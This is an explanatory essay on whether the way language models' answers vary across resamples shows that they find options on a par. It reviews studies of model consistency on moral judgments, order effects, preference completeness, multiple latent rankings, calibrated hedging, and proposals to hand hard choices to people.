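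Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch through the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why people mostly use repeatable inference for debugging and verification.

Other methods slow the server down less. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) therefore pads batches to keep their shape constant, which lets the server keep its fast kernels. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can also cause variation, so it must give the kernels the same input each time.

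At temperatures above zero, a developer must also use the same seed each time, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. With both measures, the same prompt gives the same reply, but a trivial rewording can still change which of two nearly tied options the model picks.

### Everyday disputes

People mostly use models at temperatures above zero and for questions unrelated to appeals cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested models at a temperature of 0.4 on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say they needed more information. Each model judged every post three times and a random 200 posts fifteen times.

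| Model | Mean normalized entropy (15 samples) | Posts with any disagreement in 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% |

These entropies are low. With five possible verdicts, a post scores 0.15 when fourteen of its fifteen samples agree and one differs. GPT-4.1's average would result if about 28% of the posts had one differing sample each and the rest had none.

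The researchers also rewrote the posts in ways meant to leave the quarrel unchanged. They removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, told the story in the third person, or added a line such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Verdicts were more likely to flip on posts where the model's answers had varied before the rewrite. To keep the two measurements separate, the researchers calculated entropy from fourteen of the samples and used the remaining one as the original verdict when counting flips. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. In their statistical model, raising the entropy from about 0.05 to 0.4 roughly doubled the chance of a flip, from 15–25% to 35–55%.

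Resampling can therefore reveal some fragile verdicts, but it misses many. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times on 96.1% of the posts, yet it changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the story was told from a different point of view.

### Kidneys and other recent tests

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom smokes, drinks heavily, uses drugs or eats badly. They rated how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, the illness and not getting the kidney. The study used 12 models in 19 configurations, at temperature 1, with ten sessions for each version of the story.

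The median agreement rate ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. On a five-point scale, it was 84% for whether the patient was responsible for the behaviour and 68% for whether the patient was responsible for missing out on the kidney. In a related set of stories with a seven-point scale, it was only 63% for the behaviour question. A longer scale leaves more room for small changes, and a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers the agreement rate even though the model is still on the same side.

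Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 20% for the five-point scale. That is too low for ten samples, because some answer will come up more than twice by luck. A model that chose among the five ratings at random would average an agreement rate of about 38%, and the models they tested were still far above that.

A model can answer consistently without favouring one of the options. The models also had to say who should get the kidney, and they mostly chose "decide randomly", whereas most people in the original human study gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy habit.

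Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in the summer of 2026, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models rated possible actions in moral dilemmas on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, at temperature 1. When Huang repeated a question in the same form, all of the model's ratings were identical 40% of the time, with a range of 9.5% to 78.5% across the 23 configurations. Even a change from 70 to 72 on the 100-point scale counted as a different rating. Changing the wording and format had a much larger effect. In the typical configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for about a tenth of the differences between ratings of the same dilemma in different forms.

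Recent models vary much less when they only have to pick a label. Huang also had models label written decisions by the course of action each one endorsed, a task that usually has a clear answer. An Opus model gave the same label all three times in 99.8% of cases, and a GPT model did so in 99.3%. Results are similar when models judge which of two chatbot replies is better. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a single run of Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro matched that model's majority verdict about 98% to 99% of the time.

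### Do models vary more on contested questions?

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports on four older models that answered 144 moral dilemmas 100 times each at temperature 0.7. When a dilemma set many people against a few, the models gave the same answer all 100 times in 70.3% of cases. That fell to 46.9% when the choice was between people of higher and lower status, and to 40.1% when it was between young and old. Saving more people is arguably the least controversial of these preferences, so we would expect this pattern if disagreement among people made models less consistent.

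The Reddit disputes show a similar pattern, although the evidence comes from rewording. Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped about half the time, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Part of this gap may arise because over half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and a rare verdict is more likely than a common one to be a fluke that the next run will not repeat.

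But models also vary on questions that have a correct answer. In the tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the start, compared with 50% of college mathematics questions. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked general-knowledge questions ten times each and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. Medium-sized models were consistent on 96% to 99% of the questions at their best temperature. Small ones were consistent on roughly half to four-fifths, and the basic version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on only 11% at temperature 1. A model's answers vary when it doesn't strongly favour one, which can happen because the question is open or because the model isn't good enough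 to answer it.

The legal study cannot separate these two causes, because all 500 of its cases had divided the judges, leaving no easy ones for comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still named the same party 20 times out of 20 in 89.4% of the cases, though its answers matched the court's decision only 53% of the time. Summarising the cases with o1 may have made some of them less balanced, since the models agreed with one another more often (70% to 79%) than with the courts.

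Models that each give steady answers can still disagree with one another. On the Reddit disputes, two models gave different verdicts on 29% of the posts on average, while even the least steady of the four changed its own verdict across three runs on only 13.4%. Someone who asked GPT-4.1 about the same quarrel repeatedly would usually get the same verdict, and could learn more about how open the question was by asking a different model once.

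## Does a varying answer show that the model finds the options on a par?

Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" in 62 of 100 resamples and "Barcelona" in the other 38. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed training AI agents to choose at random in certain cases, defines lacking a preference between options as having some chance of choosing each. By that definition, the split is enough to show that the model has no preference between the cities. Wang objects that an exact tie or plain ignorance could produce the same split as parity.

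These views conflict less than they seem to. An agent lacks a preference both when options are on a par and when they are exactly tied, so Thornley's definition leaves open which of the two applies. To be usable on language models, the definition also needs a threshold for how often the model must give each answer. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model sampled at temperature 1 has some chance of giving either answer. A model that answers "Barcelona" once in ten thousand runs and "Lisbon" in the rest almost certainly prefers Lisbon.

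### The identification problem

Wang begins with how AI agents handle several objectives at once. Many use scalarised optimisation, which gives each objective a weight, adds up the weighted scores and picks the option with the best total. A self-driving car's path planner, for example, combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single cost. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct. Like any single scale, this total presupposes completeness, so it can't represent parity.

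The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It keeps both Lisbon and Barcelona, because one is cheaper and the other has better architecture. But it also keeps both options in many choices that aren't hard. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The same happens with two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally. The method therefore doesn't distinguish hard choices from clear preferences or exact ties, which Wang calls the identification problem.

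Language models are a less straightforward case because they can explain fluently why a choice is hard. Wang doubts that a chatbot recommending Lisbon is making a choice at all, since good seafood and a cheap trip are not its own objectives. Even if we treat its answers as choices, they are as ambiguous as a person's. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking it over. The booking looks the same in all three cases, as does the training data developers collect from such bookings.

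One experiment rules out ignorance as an explanation by giving the model all the relevant facts. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on bundles of items that a given set of preferences leaves unranked. For example, ranking Lisbon above Barcelona, Barcelona above Rome and Rome above Oslo doesn't settle whether someone would rather visit Lisbon and Oslo or Barcelona and Rome. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got every matched question with a definite answer right. Describing the preferences in ordinary language didn't help.

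The models seem to have fallen back on a lexicographic rule, which compares the best item in each bundle first and the others only to break ties. In the example, this rule always selects Lisbon and Oslo. A model can therefore give the same answer on every resample even when the options are on a par.

### An ensemble of reward models

Wang proposes building an agent with several reward models, which are programs that score options, each with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. This differs from the usual way of combining models, which is to take a majority vote or an average.

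With the earlier holiday scores, a reward model that weights cost at 0.4 ranks Barcelona higher, and one that weights it at 0.6 ranks Lisbon higher. Adding a free breakfast changes neither ranking, so the agent still classifies the choice as hard, and the ensemble passes the small-improvement test.

But its verdicts depend on which weights the designers include. Even if half and half were the only permissible weighting, and the cities tied exactly under it, the two reward models would still rank them differently and so indicate a hard choice. Both models would give a tie only if the cities had the same score for cost and the same score for architecture. With a wide enough range of weights, at least one model could rank even the cake first.

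Disagreement within the ensemble also can't show by itself whether the options are on a par or the correct weighting is just unknown. Robust optimisation already uses ranges of weights, but it assumes that one weighting is correct and nobody knows which. Wang's ensemble assumes that several weightings are permissible and none is uniquely correct. The reward models could disagree in the same way on either assumption, so interpreting their disagreement requires knowing why the designers chose those weights. Wang's proposal is conceptual and its feasibility is untested, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

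### Turning the small-improvement test into a sampling test

For an existing language model, researchers can apply the small-improvement test by resampling three comparisons: Lisbon against Barcelona, Lisbon+ (the same trip with a free breakfast) against Lisbon, and Lisbon+ against Barcelona. They then need a prediction of what a model with a single scale of value would do. The **Bradley–Terry model**, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, provides one:

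$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Here *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the score of option *i*. This is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

If the model picks Lisbon over Barcelona half the time, the two have the same score. If it picks Lisbon+ over Lisbon 95% of the time, Lisbon+ scores higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Lisbon+ must then outscore Barcelona by the same amount, so the model should also pick it over Barcelona 95% of the time. A rate near 50% would suggest that the model's choices don't fit a single scale, and that its preferences may be incomplete.

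The starting split doesn't have to be even. If the model values both cities on a single scale and picks Lisbon over Barcelona 62% of the time, adding the same breakfast to Lisbon should raise its share to 97%. A share that stayed near 62% would also count against a single scale.

Twenty resamples of the final comparison are usually enough to tell 95% from 50%. A model that picks an option 95% of the time would pick it fewer than 15 times in only about 3 of every 10,000 such tests, while a model that picks it 50% of the time would pick it at least 15 times in about 2% of them. But if the improvement is so slight that Lisbon+ beats Lisbon only 60% of the time, researchers need about 200 resamples to tell 60% from 50%.

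| Explanation | Lisbon v. Barcelona | Lisbon+ v. Lisbon | Lisbon+ v. Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| On a par | 50% | 95% | Near 50% |
| One city is better, but the model doesn't know which | 50% | 95% | Near 50% |
| The model always picks the first-listed option | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*The last row averages over both orders of listing.*

Ignorance can give the same results as parity because a model's errors about Lisbon and Lisbon+ are related. Suppose that on each run the model roughly estimates how much better Lisbon is than Barcelona. The estimates average zero with a standard deviation of ten points, and breakfast adds one point. When the model compares Lisbon+ with Lisbon, the error about the city affects both trips equally and cancels out, so the model always chooses Lisbon+. When it compares Lisbon+ with Barcelona, the error remains, and it chooses Lisbon+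 only 54% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for this because it treats the errors about the two Lisbon trips as independent.

### The effect of list order

An **order effect** is a change of answer caused only by which option is listed first. Researchers usually deal with it by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results, but models that behave differently can get the same average. A model that picks Lisbon half the time in either order averages 50% for Lisbon, and so does a model that always picks the city listed first. The second model would give the same answer every time either prompt was resampled.

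Comparing Lisbon+ with Lisbon exposes a model that always picks the first option listed, since it will pick the trip without breakfast whenever that comes first. But the comparison misses a model that picks the first option only when it has no clear favourite. That model would reliably choose the trip with breakfast and still score 50% against Barcelona when the two orders are combined, so researchers need to report each order separately.

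Older models often chose differently when the same options were presented in a different order. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had models compare the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions, two at a time and at temperature zero. GPT-4o made the same choice in both orders for 67% of the pairs, and the most consistent model, Qwen-1.5-110B, did so for 83%. Random choices would match 50% of the time. Each question had only one right answer, so half of the pairs contained two wrong answers, and the models may have had little reason to favour either.

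The effect of list order differs between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first-listed reply on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 finding by Shi and colleagues that order matters most when the options are close in quality. We would expect this if models choose by list order when little else distinguishes the options.

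Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, go further and interpret order effects as a way for models to express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. At $10,000 it chose the money either way, and at $1,000 it chose the car. On questions without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Across many models, treating such answers as a 50–50 split also made the models' other choices easier to predict.

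This is good evidence that a model can follow list order on one question and still have a clear preference on another. It doesn't show that $3,000 and the car were exactly tied, because $10,000 is a large improvement. The small-improvement test would raise the $3,000 to something like $3,100. If GPT-4o still picked option A in both orders, "indifference" would be the wrong word, since an agent that considers two options equal should take the extra $100.

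### Does decisiveness show completeness?

Mazeika and colleagues also claim that models' preferences become more complete as the models get larger. They asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers generally presented each pair in both orders and sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. Larger models favoured one outcome more strongly and more consistently, which they interpreted as "a form of emerging completeness".

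But an agent that regards all 500 outcomes as equally good has complete preferences, even though it might pick at random every time. An agent can also be decisive without complete preferences, for example by settling every hard choice alphabetically. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" makes this hard to detect, because the model can't report that it has no preference.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be decisive even if its preferences were arranged at random, so they also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The estimated chance of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. This is better evidence of an underlying order, but it doesn't establish completeness, since the alphabetical rule never produces a cycle either.

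They also fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value and its own spread around that average. The fit was better for larger language models. But a language model's answers can fit this statistical model well and still fail the sampling test. If Lisbon and Lisbon+ have narrow spreads and Barcelona has a very wide one, the statistical model can predict that Lisbon+ beats Lisbon 95% of the time but beats Barcelona only 55% of the time. The wide spread could represent ignorance about Barcelona, or it could hide the fact that the cities are on a par.

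### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested what happens when one option gets steadily better. They took outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. MINT Lab's slides on the study, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, show a ladder for ten minutes of human happiness. It runs from "a faint flicker of contentment" through ordinary happiness at step 4 to happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

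The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept 100, all of which passed three checks. One check required GPT-5.5 to put all seven steps in the intended order. Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times at temperature zero, ten times with the two options in each order.

This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven steps of one ladder beat one alternative. If a model values happiness consistently, more intense happiness should beat the alligator at least as often as milder happiness does. The researchers therefore counted the curves that never fell, which averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations.

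| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning before answering made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but not GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models were not always more consistent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings.

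When the models compared two steps from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The inconsistencies appeared when they compared those steps with something else. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, chose happiness over the alligator less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

A curve fails this measure if it has even one small dip but passes if it is flat, so a model that saved the alligator at every step would score 100%. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fell, but a statistical test found a clear upward trend in only 58%. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without clearly rising.

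### Could parity explain the falling curves?

Incomplete preferences don't justify every inconsistency. An agent that prefers ordinary happiness to saving an alligator, and intense happiness to ordinary happiness, should also prefer intense happiness to saving the alligator. But if ordinary and intense happiness are both on a par with saving the alligator, the agent may pick ordinary happiness over saving the alligator, and saving the alligator over intense happiness. Forcing it to choose makes these picks look like preferences.

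Suppose all seven steps are on a par with the alligator, and the model picks at random with a 50% chance each time. Each win rate comes from 20 independent trials, so the seven rates will differ by chance. They come out in non-decreasing order only about 0.18% of the time, or in about five curves in 3,000. A model that handled parity by picking at random would therefore almost always fail a test that requires this order, even though it had made no mistake.

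The actual trials, however, ran at temperature zero, so they were not independent. Apart from small rounding effects, asking the same question ten times in the same order yields the same answer ten times. Even a 51–49 leaning can produce ten identical answers, so the win rates don't show how strongly a model favoured an option. Ajayi and colleagues nonetheless interpret the rates, which were close to 0 or 1, as a sign that the models committed firmly to each choice.

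Parity could still cause falls at temperature zero if the model's picks are arbitrary but fixed. Suppose the model picks the alligator at the lowest steps of the ladder and happiness at the highest, and *k* steps in between are on a par with the alligator. If the model is equally likely to pick either option at each of these steps, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible patterns, and only *k* + 1 of them never fall. With two such steps, 75% of curves would never fall, and with three, 50% would never fall. The observed average of 59.5% is between these figures, so a few arbitrary picks per curve would be enough to produce it.

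That calculation doesn't show that parity was the cause. The model may have misjudged a few close comparisons, or different wordings may have drawn its attention to different things. The curve would also pass if the model always picked the first-listed option when the choice was hard, because it would then score 50% on each of those steps.

With reasoning off, 68% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. But only three ladders concerned personal freedom and one concerned religion, so the difference could be due to a few unusual ladders. Running the comparisons at temperature 1, with "no preference" as a possible answer, would test parity more directly.

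### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices can also look inconsistent because it switches between several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven fairly small models that anyone can download. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, making 1,225 pairs. The researchers used four wordings and both orders of the options, and sampled each prompt repeatedly at the model's default temperature.

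They first checked strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. The sampling test is a special case. If Lisbon+ beats Lisbon 95% of the time and Lisbon beats Barcelona 50% of the time, Lisbon+ should beat Barcelona at least 95% of the time. The rule holds whenever the options are scored on a single scale with the same kind of independent noise on each.

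The models' choices violated transitivity more often than random noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of rankings can produce this kind of pattern. Suppose half of a model's runs follow the ranking Lisbon+, Lisbon, Barcelona, and the other half follow Barcelona, Lisbon+, Lisbon. Lisbon beats Barcelona half the time. Lisbon+ always beats Lisbon, but it also beats Barcelona only half the time. Each ranking is complete, but the mixture gives the result expected from parity. The mixture resembles Wang's ensemble, except that each run follows one ranking at random instead of requiring all the rankings to agree.

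Chawla and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

The model uses ranking *k* with probability *π*<sub>k</sub>. It then chooses by a fair coin toss with probability *α*<sub>k</sub>, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores. The researchers allowed up to five rankings.

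Adding rankings never worsens the fit to existing data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the formula to the rest, and repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most with the moral dilemmas and half-lives. It helped little or not at all with jokes and city populations, even though the method had found more than one ranking in most models in those two areas.

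Mixtures don't explain every inconsistency either. Gemma 4 31B seemed to use a single ranking for the moral dilemmas, but its choices broke the transitivity rule more than noise would explain. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish several rankings from related errors, such as the shared error in the earlier Lisbon example.

### Several rankings of the same facts

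If several rankings were a sign of parity, we would expect to find them on moral questions but not on questions about population. The next table shows the effective number of rankings for each model. This number is 1 when a single ranking accounts for all the choices, and rises as the choices spread more evenly over several.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
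| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |

*An asterisk marks a less reliable estimate, because the fitting procedure did not settle properly.*

Four of the seven models clearly had more than one ranking of cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, but 41st out of 50 in its main one. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. The model's answers vary because it has inconsistent information about Denver's population, not because that population is on a par with another city's.

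A single ranking doesn't show that a model has learned the answer either. Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models had only one ranking of half-lives because they had learned too little to form several and defaulted to an uninformative order.

Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple rankings to competing values in the moral task and to confusion in the factual ones. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing that questions about population have a right answer. The statistics look much the same in both cases, so Wang's objection still applies to the distinction between parity and ignorance, even though resampling can help to rule out an exact tie.

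Researchers could extend the test by adding information to the prompt. If they tell DeepSeek-R1 14B the population of every city on the list and its rankings then agree, the earlier variation came from ignorance. They could also give a model the prices, the weather forecast and the traveller's tastes before asking about Lisbon and Barcelona. If its answers still vary, and a free breakfast still makes little difference, the variation probably doesn't come from missing facts of that kind. Someone who believes there is one correct way to weigh cost against architecture could still say that the model doesn't know it, and no one can put the correct weighting in the prompt.

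## Do models say when a question is unsettled, and do they pick at random when they claim to?

A user who asks a question once sees only one sample from the model's answer distribution. If a model recommends Lisbon in 62% of resamples and Barcelona in 38%, its reply may still simply recommend Lisbon, without indicating that the next reply could differ. *SelfReflect* (2025) proposes that a model instead summarise its answer distribution in words, listing the possible answers and stating which it rates most likely.

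### Matching the wording to the odds

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a method from Yona and colleagues (2024) for measuring how well a model's expressions of doubt match its behaviour. The method compares two numbers between 0 and 1. Intrinsic confidence is higher when resampled answers contradict the given answer less often, and decisiveness is higher when the model words that answer more firmly. The score is one minus the difference between them. The model above has a confidence of 0.62 in "Lisbon", so it scores 0.62 if it gives that answer flatly (decisiveness 1). If it says "Lisbon, but only just" and that wording has a decisiveness of 0.6, it scores 0.98.

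The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on an average that weights every level of confidence equally. A model that never hedged would score about 0.5, so these models' hedges add fairly little information.

Developers can train models to express uncertainty more accurately. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples several answers to each prompt, estimates how often they contradict one another, and adds a hedge of matching strength. A model trained on these edited answers learns when to hedge, and the method aims to leave the content of its answers unchanged.

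A hedge of the right strength can still imply the wrong reason for doubt. If two holidays are on a par, "Lisbon is probably better" is misleading even if "probably" matches how often the model picks Lisbon when resampled, because the sentence implies that one of the holidays is better.

Resampling also misses errors that a model repeats. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), four of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model, and two of eight from a Claude Sonnet model, were supported by all three further samples. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of a set of hard science questions for every person who ran the test. When the researchers shuffled the options, its usual answer stayed the same on only 56% of 48 questions, so some of its apparent confidence came from the order of the options.

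Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply depends on how the question is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, switching to an equivalent prompt moved 4% to 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models in how many of 100 similar situations they would put one value above another, and concludes that what language models say about themselves is generic.

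### Preferences that leave the answer open

Most of these studies use factual questions, but *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* uses bundles of items that a person's preferences may leave unranked. The researchers ran each type of question 30 times on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. When one bundle was better item by item, the models almost always chose it. When neither bundle was, they gave the correct answer, "can't decide", 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of ranking.

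In at least 80% of the unsettled cases, the models chose the bundle with the best single item. Of the replies examined more closely, between 70% and 100% relied on this rule as an unstated assumption, and at most 17% stated it. The rule can give strange results. All four models always chose one highly ranked item over a bundle of lower-ranked ones, even when the bundle held more than 20. By the same logic, someone who likes pizza slightly more than sushi would give up 20 other meals for one pizza.

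With the temperature lowered to zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still never recognised an unsettled case in 60 comparisons. Letting models write code didn't help either, since they built the same assumption into their programs.

Offering "not enough information to decide" as an option had mixed effects. In another task, the models read 150 statements such as "A is preferred to B" and had to work out whether the person preferred one item to another. For some pairs, the answer followed from a chain of statements, and for others the statements gave no answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

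| Model | Unsettled pairs, open question | Unsettled pairs, option offered | Settled pairs, open question | Settled pairs, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Only Gemini clearly benefited from the option. Claude used it to recognise every unsettled pair, but also gave up on many settled ones. The high scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B on unsettled pairs are less impressive because these models often stopped searching too early and declared settled pairs unsettled too.

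These questions are open because the prompt leaves something out, and the person could often settle them by stating a preference. Parity is different because it can remain even when nobody is missing any information. Missing information should be easier for a model to notice than parity, since the model can find the gap by checking the prompt.

### Kidneys and coin tosses

Some moral dilemmas come closer to parity. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They gave each model 14 such choices, 60 times each, at temperature 1. Across the choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of models' answers, depending on the model.

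That comparison mixes two kinds of variation. The human figure measures disagreement among people, whereas the model figure measures how often one system departs from its usual answer. A person with firm views would also look very consistent.

A better test is to offer models a way to express indecision and see whether they use it. Dickerson and colleagues added "flip a coin" as a third option. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but much less than people. Replacing the option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed how often some models chose it, but the rates stayed low.

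These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In the 2026 kidney study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, models mostly chose "decide randomly" when one patient had an unhealthy habit. The two studies used different scenarios, so the difference in results might come from the scenarios as well as the models.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen the coin. The models had never chosen the coin before, but often did after the training. However, more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

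This may make the models look worse than they are. The prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, and some people are probably more willing to toss a coin than others. Suppose everyone tossed a coin in a random 30% of cases. A model that did the same would have the right overall rate, but it would disagree with the person on 70% of its own tosses and miss 70% of the person's. The best language model predicted 66% of decisions correctly, about the same as a decision tree and a small neural network trained only on these data.

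A model's willingness to abstain also depends on the topic. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models choices between demographic groups, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths, with nothing to show who was better. When the models could reply "Prefer not to answer" to questions about which group should get some advantage, nine of the ten did so at least 83% of the time. But when they were asked to compare a stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one, none abstained more than 20% of the time on one set of sentences or more than 44% on another. Neither kind of question had a correct answer, so the models may have learned to avoid choices that look discriminatory rather than to recognise when a question is unsettled.

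### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and ask a person to make them. She argues that a chooser may toss a coin when the options are uncertain or incomparable, or when a vague concept leaves the matter open, but that being on a par never makes a coin toss permissible. In her view, a person can resolve a choice between options on a par by committing to one of them, but a machine cannot. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in a 2025 talk that a machine might predict what a person would commit to, but that the prediction is no substitute because the person hasn't made the commitment.

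An interviewer in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) raised a version of the objection that this hardly matters, since neither option in a hard choice is a mistake. Chang answered with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be good, but a child who always followed them would live the life the parents wanted and give up some agency. She thinks letting AI make these choices would be worse.

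Wang objects that people often delegate choices to avoid making them. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. The same is probably true of automated trading. Wang would therefore focus on decisions that are neither frequent nor urgent.

Chang's position leaves some room for picking at random. Her rule against coin tosses concerns only how the options compare, and she treats saving time as a separate kind of reason. When a self-driving car has half a second to choose a lane, saving time is a strong reason to pick at random.

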